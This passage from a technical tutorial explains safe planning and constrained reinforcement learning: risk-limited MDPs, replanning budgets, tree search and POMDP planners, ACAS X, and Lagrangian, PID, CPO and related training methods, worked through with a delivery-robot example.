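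A designer may still want to forbid randomisation. If the robot fell on the wet slope, the owner would have to explain that it went that way because of a random number. Forbidding randomisation reduces the delivery robot's success rate from 0.845 to 0.83, or by 15 deliveries per thousand runs. It can also make planning harder, since each choice of action becomes a yes-or-no variable, which linear programming alone can't handle.

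In this example, losing those 15 deliveries is easy to accept because they come with 30 extra falls. A CMDP doesn't penalize risk below the limit, so its optimal policy will take more risk, up to that limit, for even a very small gain. Before accepting a policy that reaches the limit, a designer should check how much is gained from the last part of the risk. If one more delivery isn't worth two more falls, the limit is too high.

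### Why the agent cannot simply replan midway

In ordinary planning, an optimal policy remains optimal from every state it leads to (Bellman's principle of optimality). An agent can therefore stop halfway, plan again from its current state and arrive at a policy just as good as the original. Many real systems replan to cope with surprises, but replanning can go wrong under a risk limit.

Suppose the delivery robot looks outside and then makes a new plan with a fresh limit of 0.05. In dry weather it takes the short route, with a risk of 0.04, and leaves the other 0.01 unused. In wet weather it may take the short route with probability only 0.05/0.20 = 0.25. The probability of delivery falls from 0.845 to 0.5 × 0.96 + 0.5 × 0.725 = 0.8425. The original plan could accept a risk of 0.06 on wet runs because dry runs used only 0.04, but the new plan limits the risk on wet runs to 0.05.

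Here the mistake makes the robot slightly too cautious, but in longer tasks it can lead the agent to take far too much risk. If a run has 20 stages and the planner allows a new risk of 0.05 at each, the agent's probability of surviving the whole run may be only 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36. The total risk is then about 0.64, almost 13 times the intended limit.

*On constrained Markov decision processes* (Haviv, 1996) shows that a CMDP can have a unique optimal policy that violates Bellman's principle. *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints* (Chong, Miller and Adaska, 2011) works through Haviv's example with numbers. The agent may spend at most 0.125 of its time in bad states, on average over all runs. Half the runs lead to a region where it spends 0.2 of its time in bad states whatever it does. The other half lead to a choice between action a, which earns $10 per step, and action b, which earns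 $20 per step but puts the agent in bad states 0.1 of the time. When the agent plans from the start, b breaks the limit, because the average is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.15. If the agent starts at the choice instead, b is within the limit and clearly better.

Chong and colleagues show that the original policy remains optimal if the agent carries the right limit forward. In Haviv's example, the unlucky half of the runs uses 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 of the 0.125. This leaves 0.025 for the other half, so the limit at the choice is 0.025/0.5 = 0.05, which rules out b. The same calculation gives the delivery robot a limit of (0.05 − 0.5 × 0.04)/0.5 = 0.06 on wet runs. An agent that replans must therefore keep track of how much risk it is still allowed. Misra and colleagues (2023), in *On Bellman's principle of optimality and Reinforcement learning for safety-constrained Markov decision process*, note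 that Bellman's principle may fail in any task where the agent must reach a target while limiting the probability of entering an unsafe set.

But a limit carried forward in this way can become far too loose in rare situations. Chong and colleagues give the example of someone who wants to limit the risk of going broke and has a small chance of winning the lottery. If that chance is below 1 in 11, the optimal plan after a win is to squander the money, because wins are so rare that going broke after one barely changes the average risk. The delivery robot has the same problem if wet weather occurs in only 1% of runs. Always taking the short route then has a violation probability of 0.99 × 0.04 + 0.01 × 0.20 = 0.0416, which is within the limit, so the best policy sends the robot down the slope even when it is wet and the risk is 0.20.

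Haviv proposes applying the limit to every run separately. Chong and colleagues note that no policy could then meet the limit in Haviv's own example, because half the runs exceed it regardless of what the agent does. The delivery robot would have to avoid unsafe states with certainty. Chong and colleagues suggest limiting only the consequences that the agent's decisions can still affect. For a robot near people, a sensible compromise is to set one limit for the whole run and another for each foreseeable condition, such as wet weather. If both limits are 0.05, the policy with a success rate of 0.8425 is the right one, although it completes fewer deliveries in order to protect people on wet days.

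### Policies that change over time

Altman's result about policies that depend only on the present state holds when later steps count for less or when every run is sure to end. An agent that can wait safely forever may need a policy that depends on more than the present state. Stationary policies use the same action probabilities every time the agent visits a state. Omidi, Begum and colleagues (2026) prove in *Computing Optimal Non-stationary Policies for the Probabilistic Reach—Avoid Problems* that, under the same risk limit, a policy that changes over time can have a higher probability of reaching the goal than any stationary policy, by a margin as close to 1 as one likes.

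In their proof, the agent repeatedly faces the same choice between waiting and trying. Waiting changes nothing. Each try leaves the agent where it is with probability 0.9. Otherwise the run ends, in an unsafe state with probability β or at the goal with probability 1 − β. A stationary policy that tries with any positive probability will keep trying until the run ends, so its violation probability is β. If the risk limit is below β, the only stationary policy that meets it is to wait forever.

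The agent does much better if it chooses at random once, at the start, and keeps to that choice. With β = 0.1 and a risk limit of 0.09, it can choose to try until the end with probability 0.9 and to wait forever with probability 0.1. Its violation probability is then 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and its probability of reaching the goal is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, compared with 0 for every stationary policy within the limit.

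Frozen Lake without a step limit behaves the same way. A stationary policy that ever leaves the top row will keep leaving it until the player reaches the goal or falls in, and the player falls in with probability at least 3/17. With a risk limit of 0.05, the best stationary policy is therefore to pace the top row forever. A lottery that tries for the goal with probability 0.05/(3/17) ≈ 0.28, and otherwise paces the top row, reaches the goal with probability 0.28 × 14/17 ≈ 0.23. The linear program above would find no solution here, because pacing forever makes the expected number of visits infinite.

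Omidi and colleagues handle such cases with a linear program that has a second set of variables for the agent's long-run behaviour. They use its solution to construct two stationary policies and a rule for switching once, at random, from one to the other. The agent needs to remember only whether it has switched. They tested the method on a simulated ship that drifts in the wind and must reach a port without hitting an island or a riverbank. The ship can also anchor safely in shallow water.

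| Required probability of staying safe | Reaches port | Anchors for good | Hits island or bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.083 | 0.867 | 0.050 |
| 0.85 | 0.401 | 0.449 | 0.150 |
| 0.65 | 0.669 | 0 | 0.331 |

The largest gain over a stationary policy was 16%, with the probability of reaching the goal rising from 0.138 to 0.160. At some safety levels there was no gain. These figures may overstate the benefit, because the comparison policy came from the same linear program and was not necessarily the best stationary policy. The guarantees apply only to a grid version of the river, with transition probabilities estimated from 100 simulated samples per state and action.

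If runs have a time limit, a designer has a simpler way to get policies that change over time. *A Sample-Efficient Algorithm for Episodic Finite-Horizon MDP with Constraints* (2020) describes a linear program with a separate variable for each combination of state, action and time step, so the policy can depend on the time step. The drawback is that a limit of 100 steps means about 100 times as many variables.

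### Software and model sizes

Designers rarely need to program these calculations themselves. Probabilistic model checkers are programs that take a model and a precisely stated question, such as the highest probability of reaching the goal without a fall, and calculate the answer. Two of the best known are PRISM and Storm. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual steps. The user writes a short description of the rules, the program generates every state the rules allow and solves the equations, and the user can then extract the best policy. Storm can also handle questions with several objectives, such as how to make the most deliveries while limiting falls.

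Most such tools rely on value iteration. *The revised practitioner's guide to MDP model checking algorithms* (Hartmanns, Junges and colleagues, 2026) reports that value iteration can take exponential time in the worst case, whereas linear programming needs only polynomial time. *The Probabilistic Model Checker Storm* (2020) describes an option to calculate with exact fractions and safeguards against stopping value iteration too early.

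Volk and colleagues' main example is a children's board game in which players must pick all the fruit before a raven arrives. A reduced version has 90 states and the full game about 22,500. Omidi and colleagues solved a larger model, of a simulated pendulum, with about 40,000 states and 81 actions, or 3.3 million state-action pairs. They used a linear program on a workstation with 256 GB of memory. *A storm is Coming* (2017) reports that Storm solved 361 of 380 standard tasks and PRISM solved 346.

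Each variable added to a model multiplies the number of states, so a small addition can make the model too large to solve. A robot on a grid of 100 by 100 squares with 100 battery levels has a million states. Adding one pedestrian who may be on any of the squares raises that to ten billion.

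## Planning in large or partly observed environments

Exact methods list every state and assume that the agent always knows which one it is in. A city has too many combinations of position and traffic to list, and a robot with a poor sensor may not know whether the ground ahead is wet. In these cases, planners usually work online. They look ahead from the present situation, choose one action, observe what happens and plan again. If there is a risk limit, they must also work out how much of the permitted risk to carry over to each new plan.

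### Tree search under a risk limit

Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) is the standard way to look ahead in large problems. Each node of the tree represents a history of actions and results, starting from the present. The program needs only a simulator that can draw random next states, and it repeats four steps until time runs out:

1. It follows the tree downwards, choosing actions that have looked good or that it has rarely tried.
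2. At the edge of the tree, it adds a new node.
3. It estimates what would follow from there, for example by simulating a simple policy for the rest of the run.
4. It passes the estimate back to every node along the path.

Ordinary MCTS stores a visit count and an average reward for each action. With a risk limit, a node needs more information because the best action depends on how much risk the agent may still take. *Threshold UCT* (Kurečka, Nevyhoštěný and colleagues, 2024) stores a set of pairs in each node. Each pair gives an expected cost and the highest expected reward available at that cost. The pairs form a Pareto curve, along which the agent can gain reward only by accepting more cost. If entering an unsafe state costs 1 and ends the run, the undiscounted expected cost is the probability of entering one.

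The delivery robot example shows how the program computes these pairs up the tree. In dry weather, the pairs are (0, 0.70) for the long route and (0.04, 0.96) for the short one. In wet weather, they are (0, 0.70) and (0.20, 0.80). To get the pairs before the robot looks outside, the program weights each branch's pairs by the branch's probability, adds each weighted pair from one branch to each from the other, and deletes any result that is worse than another pair or a mixture of pairs. This leaves (0, 0.70), (0.02, 0.83) and (0.12, 0.88). The risk limit of 0.05 is 30% of the way from 0.02 to 0.12, so mixing the last two pairs in that proportion gives a delivery probability of 0.845, the same as the exact solution.

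To choose an action, Threshold UCT finds the pairs just below and just above the limit and picks randomly between their actions, with probabilities that make the expected cost equal the limit. If every pair is over the limit, it takes the action with the lowest expected cost. After observing the result, it replaces the limit with the risk budget, which is the risk the plan allows for that branch. On wet runs, the robot's new limit is 0.06, the same as in the exact calculation.

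The planner *Vulcan* (2018) cuts off search branches that exceed a local risk limit. *Reinforcement Learning of Risk-Constrained Policies in Markov Decision Processes* (2020) stores a predicted reward and a predicted risk in each node, then solves a linear program over the tree to choose an action.

Kurečka and colleagues compared Threshold UCT with two earlier planners in a simulation of Manhattan traffic with about 10²¹ states. The agent received a reward of 1 for each maintenance request it served and a penalty of 0.1 for each one it accepted but reached late. CC-POMCP, which uses a single adjustable weight on penalties, refused almost all requests and earned as little as a tenth of Threshold UCT's reward. RAMCP builds its tree without using penalties and includes them only when choosing an action. Its risk budget often grew so large that the limit had no effect.

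Threshold UCT's average cost was within the limit in about 74% of the test configurations. In every configuration, a statistical test indicated that its expected cost was no more than 0.05 above the limit. That margin may be acceptable for late maintenance, but it would let the delivery robot fall at twice the permitted rate.

Kurečka and colleagues prove that if some policy meets the limit, Threshold UCT can make any excess over it arbitrarily small by running enough simulations per action. The proof does not establish how many are enough, and in the Manhattan test the planner ran only about 390. The planner also gives every new node a pair with zero cost to encourage exploration, so branches it has barely explored can look safer than they are.

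### When the agent cannot see its state

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is an MDP in which the agent receives observations, such as sensor readings, instead of the state itself. The agent keeps a belief, which gives the probability of each state in light of everything it has done and observed. After action a and observation o, it updates belief b to b′:

b′(s′) ∝ O(o | a, s′) Σ P(s′ | s, a) b(s)

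The sum predicts the next state from the old belief, and O(o | a, s′) is the probability of observing o if the next state is s′. The symbol ∝ means the agent then rescales the results to add up to 1. The hidden part of the state can also be another person's plan. For example, the driving planner in *Online Risk-Bounded Motion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles in Dynamic Environments* (2019) keeps a belief about the manoeuvres that nearby drivers intend.

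Suppose the delivery robot can't see the weather and relies on a moisture sensor that is right 80% of the time. After a "dry" reading, it assigns probability 0.8 to dry weather, so the short route has a fall risk of 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.072. After a "wet" reading, the risk is 0.168. The best policy within the limit takes the short route after every "dry" reading and after one "wet" reading in six. The robot then delivers with probability 0.825, compared with 0.845 when it sees the weather perfectly.

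Replacing the state with the belief turns a POMDP into an MDP with infinitely many states. *Anytime Probabilistically Constrained Provably Convergent Online Belief Space Planning* (2024) notes that solving such problems exactly is undecidable, meaning no algorithm can solve all of them. Planners therefore search a tree of beliefs that starts from the current one.

To calculate the risk of a plan, the planner first adds up the probability that the belief gives to unsafe states. Call this r. It then removes those states, rescales the rest and looks ahead from there, so that it doesn't count a run that has already failed a second time. If observation i has probability wᵢ in the remaining runs and leads to a later risk eᵢ, the total risk is:

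e = r + (1 − r) Σ wᵢ eᵢ

Santana, Thiébaux and Williams (2016) derive this quantity, the execution risk, and use it in a search algorithm called RAO*. For each action, the algorithm computes an estimate that never overestimates later risk, and it discards the action if this estimate puts the total over the limit. For example, with a limit of 0.05 and r = 0.01, the average later risk can be at most (0.05 − 0.01)/0.99 ≈ 0.040. If one of two equally likely observations leads to a risk of at least 0.09, the average is at least 0.045, and the algorithm can discard the action without examining the other branch.

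An action that has not been ruled out may still be too risky because its estimated risk can be too low, so the planner has to check the full risk after exploring further. RAO* finds the best deterministic policy for a fixed number of steps. For the robot with the moisture sensor, that policy takes the short route only after a "dry" reading, and the robot makes the delivery with probability 0.814 and falls with probability 0.036.

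Zhitnikov and Indelman (2022), in *Risk Aware Adaptive Belief-dependent Probabilistically Constrained Continuous POMDP Planning*, object that this kind of limit averages over observations. In their example, three equally likely observations lead to beliefs under which the agent is safe with probability 0.1, 1 and 1. The average is 0.7, which meets a requirement of 0.7 even though one of the observations leaves the agent with a 0.9 probability of being unsafe. They propose setting a minimum safety for each belief and limiting the share of futures that fall below it.

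In a navigation test with a required safety of 0.9, their planner, which limited the risk of each belief, collided in 2 of 50 runs, while one that used the averaged limit collided in 19. This supports limiting the risk of each belief. However, neither planner guaranteed a collision risk of at most 0.1 for a whole run, because both looked only one step ahead and applied the limit separately at each of 21 steps. Under such a rule, the probability of a collision during a run could be as high as 1 − 0.9²¹ ≈ 0.89.

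*Risk-Averse Online POMDP Planning via CVaR of the Immediate Cost* (2026) takes a simpler approach, replacing the average cost over the belief with the CVaR of that cost. This gives more weight to a small chance of being in a very costly state. Existing planners need only a new cost calculation to use this method, but it does not directly limit the probability of a violation during a run.

### Learning to estimate the risk

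Simulating every possible future to its end is slow when each step also requires a belief update. *ConstrainedZero* (Moss, Jamgochian and colleagues, 2024) describes a planner that trains a neural network to predict the eventual reward, the best action and the probability of failure from a belief. The search calls this network at the edge of the tree instead of simulating further. If an action has an immediate failure probability p and the network predicts a later failure probability p′, the planner passes p + δ(1 − p)p′ up the tree, where δ is a discount factor rather than the risk limit. With p = 0.02, p′ = 0.05 and no discounting (δ = 1), the result is 0.069. Each node stores the average of these results, and the search considers only actions whose average is within its current risk limit.

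During the search, the planner raises that limit for a belief when an action looks riskier than the limit allows. Otherwise it lowers the limit, but never below the user's target. This guarantees that at least one action is available even when all of them look too risky. The table gives failure rates over 100 runs, including versions with a fixed limit and without the neural network.

| Problem | Target | ConstrainedZero | Fixed limit | No network |
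|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a position with a noisy sensor | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.66 | 0.01 |
| Avoiding an aircraft | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.32 |
| Storing CO₂ underground | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.69 | 1.00 |

The adjustable limit worked much better than the fixed one, but it weakens the guarantee, because the planner may choose an action whose estimated risk exceeds the user's target. Moss and colleagues acknowledge that the final risk can deviate from the target when the estimates are approximate. One hundred runs are also too few to confirm a 1% target, because a planner with a true failure rate of 3% would have no failures in about 5% of such tests.

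### Aircraft collision avoidance: ACAS X

The aircraft problem in the table is a small version of the one solved by ACAS X, a family of collision-avoidance systems for real aircraft. Airliners have long carried an older system, TCAS, which tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. Engineers wrote the rules for TCAS by hand. For ACAS X, they instead describe how aircraft move and assign a penalty to each bad result, and a computer calculates when to give an alert.

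In Moss and colleagues' version, the state consists of the relative altitude, the relative vertical speed, the previous action and the time until the aircraft meet. A near collision occurs if the aircraft are within 50 metres of each other vertically when that time reaches zero. In the full system, before any aircraft flies, a computer uses dynamic programming to work backwards from this moment on a grid of states and stores the expected cost of each action in a table.

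During a flight, the system estimates the other aircraft's position and speed from noisy sensors and keeps several possible states, each with a weight. It looks up the cost of each action in each state, averages the costs by weight and chooses the action with the lowest average. This is fast enough for an aircraft's computer, and engineers can inspect the table in advance. However, the costs in the table are calculated as if the system will know the exact state from the next step onwards, so it gives no value to actions that would improve its information.

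ACAS X balances safety against needless alerts through penalties instead of a risk limit. When Moss and colleagues plan with penalties, they assign a penalty of 100 to a near collision and 1 to a first alert or a reversal. An alert is then worthwhile only if it lowers the probability of a near collision by more than 0.01. A higher collision penalty makes the system warn earlier and more often, including when the aircraft would have passed safely. Too many needless alerts disrupt traffic, and pilots may learn to ignore them.

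The developers of ACAS X found that it had a lower collision risk and issued fewer alerts than TCAS in simulated encounters. These results depend on how well the simulations represent real encounters and how promptly pilots respond. RTCA, a US body that writes aviation standards, published the standard for the airliner version, ACAS Xa, in 2018 and one for larger drones, ACAS Xu, in 2020.

### Continuous motion

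A drone's position and speed can take any value, so planners often divide them into a grid. With 12 quantities and ten values for each, the grid has 10¹² cells. Timing is another difficulty. *Safety-critical Control Under Partial Observability* (2026) points out that a single tree search has to serve both safety, which often requires frequent corrections, and good performance, which requires looking further ahead in coarser steps.

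*Maximizing Reach-Avoid Probabilities for Linear Stochastic Systems via Control Architectures* (Schmid, Choi and colleagues, 2026) divides the control task between two controllers. The method applies to linear systems, in which the rates of change are weighted sums of the state, the control inputs and random noise. In the paper's example, a simulated quadcopter with 12 state variables must reach a target within 100 seconds without touching a wall.

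The lower controller follows a reference path, correcting the motion every 0.1 seconds. It does not account for the walls or the noise, but it must bring the quadcopter to a level hover at a set height every 2.5 seconds. Only the two horizontal coordinates can differ at those moments, so the upper controller needs only a two-dimensional grid. The upper controller uses dynamic programming to choose among 100 commands for the lower controller, maximising the reach-avoid probability over 40 steps. On one course, the quadcopter waits in a corner for 25 seconds until the noise pushes it into a good position to enter a narrow gap.

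Treating every point in a grid cell as if it were the cell's centre introduces errors. Schmid and colleagues allow for these errors by shrinking the safe area and the target, and by valuing each move according to the worst nearby cell. They prove that the calculated probability is a lower bound on the true one if the transition probabilities are exact.

| Course | Calculated lower bound | Successes in 100 simulated flights |
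|---|---|---|
| Simple | 0.995 | 91 |
| ETH + MIT | 0.720 | 59 |
| Zigzag | 0.003 | 44 |
| Labyrinth | 0.003 | 40 |
| Balls | 0.000002 | 10 |

On the first two courses, the success rate was below the supposed lower bound. Schmid and colleagues attribute this to sampling error, because they estimated the transition probabilities from 200 simulated flights per command and tested each policy in only 100. On the simple course, the small number of test flights can't be the main cause, because nine failures in 100 would be almost impossible with a success probability of 0.995. The planner also favours commands that happened to do well in the recorded flights, which tends to make its estimates too high. On the other three courses, the bound holds but is too low to be very useful. A finer grid would raise it but take longer to calculate.

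### How these planners fail

Simulations can miss rare dangers. If a danger occurs in one simulation in a thousand, a search with 400 simulations misses it about two times in three and estimates the risk as zero. Engineers can detect this problem by repeating the search with different random numbers or many more simulations. If the estimated risk changes substantially, the original search used too few simulations. A neural network may not help, because it can also miss a danger that was absent from its training runs.

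A planner can also miss dangers that lie beyond its planning horizon. If a car needs five seconds to brake but plans only three seconds ahead, it may not detect a risk until a crash is unavoidable. The estimated risk then jumps suddenly, often putting every available action over the limit. Stopping RAO* early has a similar effect, because its risk estimates for unexplored branches can be too low. A safer design uses a worst-case risk estimate for any branch that the search has not finished.

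More computing time doesn't correct a wrong belief. Suppose the delivery robot's moisture sensor sticks at "dry". The robot then takes the short route every time and falls in 12% of runs, although the planner still calculates a 5% risk. The fault can be detected from the readings. Half of them should be "wet", so a working sensor would give ten "dry" readings in a row with a probability of only about 0.001. Many planners also approximate the belief with a limited number of sample states. With 500 samples, a hazard with probability 0.001 is missing from the belief about 61% of the time, and the planner then treats it as impossible.

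## Training a policy under a cost limit

Linear programming gives the best policy within a risk limit, but it needs the transition probabilities and a list of every state. Without either, an agent can still learn by running its current policy many times, estimating the average reward and cost, adjusting the policy slightly and repeating. The policy is often a neural network, so each adjustment changes the network's parameters. The main methods differ in how they account for the cost limit when adjusting the policy. For most of them, the proofs cover only the final policy, not the ones tried during training.

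### A fixed penalty for falls

The simplest approach subtracts a penalty from the reward whenever something goes wrong. Suppose the delivery robot earns 1 for a delivery and loses λ for a fall. The short route is worth taking if λ is below the number of extra deliveries it gives per extra fall. That number is 6.5 in dry weather and 0.5 in wet weather.

| Weight on a fall | Robot's policy | Goal | Fall |
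|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Always short | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| Between 0.5 and 6.5 | Short only when dry | 0.83 | 0.02 |
| Above 6.5 | Always long | 0.70 | 0 |

The best policy within the risk limit of 0.05 takes the short route on 30% of wet runs and delivers with probability 0.845. No penalty weight makes this policy the only optimal one. At a weight of exactly 0.5, the extra deliveries on wet runs balance the penalty for the extra falls, so every mixture of the two routes gets the same score. The robot might learn the 30% policy, but it might just as well learn to take the short route every time and fall in 12% of runs.

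In larger problems the designer doesn't know the thresholds, which can be close together. In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) tried fixed weights on a simulated four-legged robot that was rewarded for running in a wide circle but had to stay inside a narrower area. The robot incurred very high costs with a weight of 1, while with a weight of 5 it kept costs low but never learned to earn any reward.

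### Adjusting the weight during training

The Lagrangian method treats the weight as an unknown to solve for. Let J(π) be the expected total reward of policy π, C(π) its expected total cost and d the cost limit. The method combines them into one quantity:

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ(C(π) − d)

The weight λ ≥ 0 is called the Lagrange multiplier. For a fixed λ, maximising L is ordinary reinforcement learning with a penalty of λ per unit of cost. Let g(λ) be the highest L that any policy achieves. A policy within the limit has C(π) ≤ d, so its L is at least its reward. Therefore g(λ) is an upper bound on the best reward available within the limit, and the λ that minimises g gives the tightest such bound.

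For the delivery robot, with a cost of 1 for a fall, L is 0.88 − 0.07λ under "always short" and 0.83 + 0.03λ under "short only when dry". Up to λ = 6.5, g(λ) is the larger of the two. It is smallest where the lines cross, at λ = 0.5, and its value there, 0.845, equals the best delivery probability within the limit. The multiplier is also the rate at which this best probability rises with the risk limit, so raising the limit by 0.01 would add about 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005.

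In training, nobody can draw these lines in advance. Kushwaha and colleagues show that the slope of g at λ is d − C(π), where π is the best policy for that λ. Moving down the slope gives the update rule

λ ← max(0, λ + α(C(π) − d))

where α is a step size. The weight rises while the policy costs too much and falls while there is room to spare. Training alternates between this update and an improvement of the policy.

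### Why the multiplier oscillates

Suppose the robot finds the best policy for each new λ. It takes the short route in all weather until λ passes 0.5, then only in dry weather until λ drops below 0.5 again. Each update raises λ by 0.07α in the first case and lowers it by 0.03α in the second, so over a long training period the robot follows "always short" about 30% of the time, and its average fall probability is 0.05. Saving every policy and picking one at random for each delivery would therefore give the best policy within the cost limit, but keeping only the last one gives a fall probability of 0.12 or 0.02, depending on when training stopped.

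A neural network changes more gradually, but the problem remains. Let w be the probability that the robot takes the short route in wet weather. Training changes w in proportion to 0.5 − λ and changes λ in proportion to w − 0.3. If w starts above 0.3, λ rises until w has fallen to 0.3. At that point λ is at its peak, above 0.5, so w keeps falling. λ returns to 0.5 only after w has spent a while below 0.3, and by then the robot is far too cautious.

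Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, recognised this as a familiar problem in control engineering. The ordinary multiplier adds up all past violations, which engineers call integral control, and controllers of this kind tend to react late. Their remedy is PID control, which adds a proportional and a derivative term:

```
excess   = C − d
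total    = max(0, total + excess)
increase = max(0, C − previous C)
λ        = max(0, K_P × excess + K_I × total + K_D × increase)
```

The proportional term, with strength K_P, raises λ as soon as the cost goes over the limit and lowers it as soon as the cost drops below. The derivative term, with strength K_D, raises λ when the cost is climbing, even if the cost is still within the limit. The integral term, with strength K_I, is necessary because the other two are zero once the cost is steady at the limit, and the robot still needs a weight of 0.5 there.

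The table shows the effect for the delivery robot, which always takes the short route in dry conditions and starts with w = 1 and λ = 0. Each update adds 0.5 × (0.5 − λ) to w and keeps w between 0 and 1. Both versions use K_I = 5, and the second adds K_P = 10.

| Update | λ, integral only | Fall probability | λ, with proportional term | Fall probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.120 | 0 | 0.120 |
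| 4 | 1.18 | 0.051 | 0.67 | 0.043 |
| 8 | 0.73 | 0.020 | 0.44 | 0.047 |
| 12 | 0.22 | 0.048 | 0.50 | 0.051 |
| 16 | 0.54 | 0.078 | 0.50 | 0.050 |
| 20 | 0.75 | 0.028 | 0.50 | 0.050 |

At updates 4 and 12, the integral-only version happens to be close to the limit, but it is only passing through.

Stooke and colleagues found the same pattern in Safety Gym, the predecessor of Safety Gymnasium. With the ordinary method, costs oscillated or overshot the limit in most of its tasks. In a hard task where a four-legged robot must press buttons, a proportional term damped the oscillations at every cost limit from 50 to 200. Raising K_I alone also removed them, but the reward dropped because noisy cost estimates made the multiplier swing between extremes. A derivative term prevented the initial overshoot.

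The right multiplier also depends on the scale of the rewards. If a designer multiplies all rewards by 10, λ must also be 10 times as large, and the controller settings no longer fit. Stooke and colleagues therefore rescale the cost part of each policy update to the same size as the reward part. With this change, learning was almost identical when they varied the reward scale by a factor of 100.

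PID control reduces violations during training but does not guarantee that there will be none. The convergence proofs for ordinary Lagrangian methods don't rule out violations during training either. Stooke and colleagues point out that these proofs require the multiplier to change more slowly than the policy, so the agent may go through many unsafe policies before the penalty takes full effect.

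### Keeping every update within the limit

Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), the method of Achiam and colleagues, aims to keep every policy within the limit during training. It uses a trust region, meaning that each new policy must stay close to the current one. The distance between them is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two sets of action probabilities differ, averaged over the states the agent visits. From the current policy πₖ, CPO chooses the next policy π as follows:

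```
maximise     estimated gain in reward
subject to   C(πₖ) + estimated change in cost ≤ d
             average KL divergence between π and πₖ ≤ κ
```

The estimates come from runs of the current policy. For each action, the program computes the advantage, which is how much more reward or cost the action brings than the policy's average from that state. It then averages the advantages using the new policy's action probabilities. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026), which extends the method, explains that this works for small changes because the estimates have the same values and gradients as the true reward and cost at the current policy. The estimates become less accurate as the policy changes more, because a changed policy also visits different states.

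Achiam and colleagues prove a limit on the resulting error. If the current policy allows a step that meets the estimated limit, the next policy satisfies

C(π) ≤ d + √(2κ) γε / (1 − γ)²

where ε is the largest average cost advantage of the new policy in any state, ignoring its sign. This holds during training, which is rare among these methods, but the bound is very loose. With κ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, which are common settings, the permitted excess is about 1,400ε. If each step costs at most 1, the discounted total can never exceed 1/(1 − γ) = 100, so the bound is empty once ε is above about 0.07.

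Sampling errors can still push the policy over the limit. If no policy in the trust region appears to meet the limit, CPO takes a recovery step, which ignores reward and reduces cost as fast as the trust region allows. Achiam and colleagues also create a safety margin by adding to the cost a learned estimate of the probability of entering an unsafe state soon. In their tests, this almost completely offset the approximation errors.

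CPO calculates a new multiplier at every update, so it doesn't have to wait for one to build up. With the ordinary Lagrangian method, by contrast, the four-legged robot's costs stayed near the limit until it learned to run, around the 350th update, and then rose faster than the multiplier could adjust. Starting with a multiplier of 1,000 kept a simpler robot safe but greatly reduced its reward. CPO kept costs close to the limit in all the tasks. In Safety Gym, however, simple Lagrangian methods did as well as CPO or better, according to an earlier comparison cited by Stooke and colleagues.

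### Switching between reward and cost

*CRPO* (Xu, Liang and Lan, 2020) uses no multiplier. Before each update, the algorithm estimates the current policy's expected cost. If the estimate is at most the limit d plus a small tolerance η, the update increases reward. Otherwise, it reduces cost. If the policy breaks several limits, the algorithm may choose any one of the costs that are over their limits to reduce.

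For the delivery robot, this means lowering w whenever the estimated fall probability is above 0.05 + η and raising it otherwise. If the steps are small, w hovers just above 0.3. No stored penalty has to decay first, so each switch between lowering and raising w takes effect at once. The policy still crosses the limit repeatedly, and the guarantee applies only to the output policy, which the program picks at random from those whose estimated cost was acceptable.

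Xu and colleagues tested the method on two simulated balancing and swinging tasks, each with two cost limits. The method followed the limits almost exactly, while a Lagrangian method with a carefully tuned step size was sometimes too strict and sometimes too lax. The results changed little over a wide range of η.

### Putting the remaining budget into the state

A policy whose only input is the robot's position can't switch to safer actions after high costs early in an episode. *Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) solves this by adding the remaining cost budget z to the state. The budget z starts at the cost limit d, and after a step with cost c it becomes (z − c)/γ. At each step, the agent gets the normal reward while z is at least 0, and a large penalty n instead once z is negative.

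The result is an ordinary MDP without a separate constraint, so any reinforcement learning algorithm can train on it. Sootla and colleagues prove that this MDP has an optimal policy that depends only on the state and the remaining budget. As n grows, the optimal values approach those of a problem in which exceeding the budget is infinitely bad. A designer can also start each training run with a different budget and get one policy that works for all those budgets.

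This limit caps the total cost of every run, which is much stricter than limiting the average. A fall costs the delivery robot 1, so under a cap of 0.05 no run may include a fall, and the robot has to take the long route. The cap suits quantities that build up gradually, such as heat or a radiation dose. In practice the penalty n is finite, so the agent may exceed the cap if the reward is worth more than the penalty, and it may do so many times before it learns from the penalty.

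### When the limit is zero

All of these methods have problems when the cost limit is zero, the target that Wagner and colleagues defend for critical hazards. Costs are never negative, so a Lagrange multiplier that adds up violations can only rise. The agent stays unsafe for a long time if the multiplier starts low, and a multiplier that becomes too high stays that way.

Wagner and colleagues show a different problem with CPO using two states. In the first state, only action a leads to the second state, where the agent earns a reward of 1. In the second state, action a incurs a cost and action b is safe. The best policy takes a and then b, which earns the reward at no cost. An untrained agent might choose each action with probability 0.5.

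Let p be the probability of choosing a in the first state and q the probability of choosing a in the second. The expected cost is proportional to pq, so the agent can reduce it by lowering either probability. The trust region keeps every probability above 0, so CPO cannot bring the cost to exactly zero in one update and stays in recovery. No recovery step raises p, because that would increase the cost and use up part of the permitted change. The cost approaches zero, but p never rises above 0.5, and the agent never earns more than half the available reward.

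Wagner and colleagues' method, SB-TRPO, asks for less safety improvement at each step. Let cₖ* be the lowest cost that any policy in the trust region can achieve. The next policy maximises reward subject to

C(π) ≤ C(πₖ) − β(C(πₖ) − cₖ*)

where β, the safety bias, is between 0 and 1. For example, if the current cost is 10 and the lowest cost within reach is 6, then β = 0.75 requires a cost of at most 7. A method that insisted on 6 would usually have only one way to get there, while a target of 7 leaves some choice, which the agent can use to gain reward. In the two-state example, it can lower q without giving up on p. Setting β = 1 gives CPO again.

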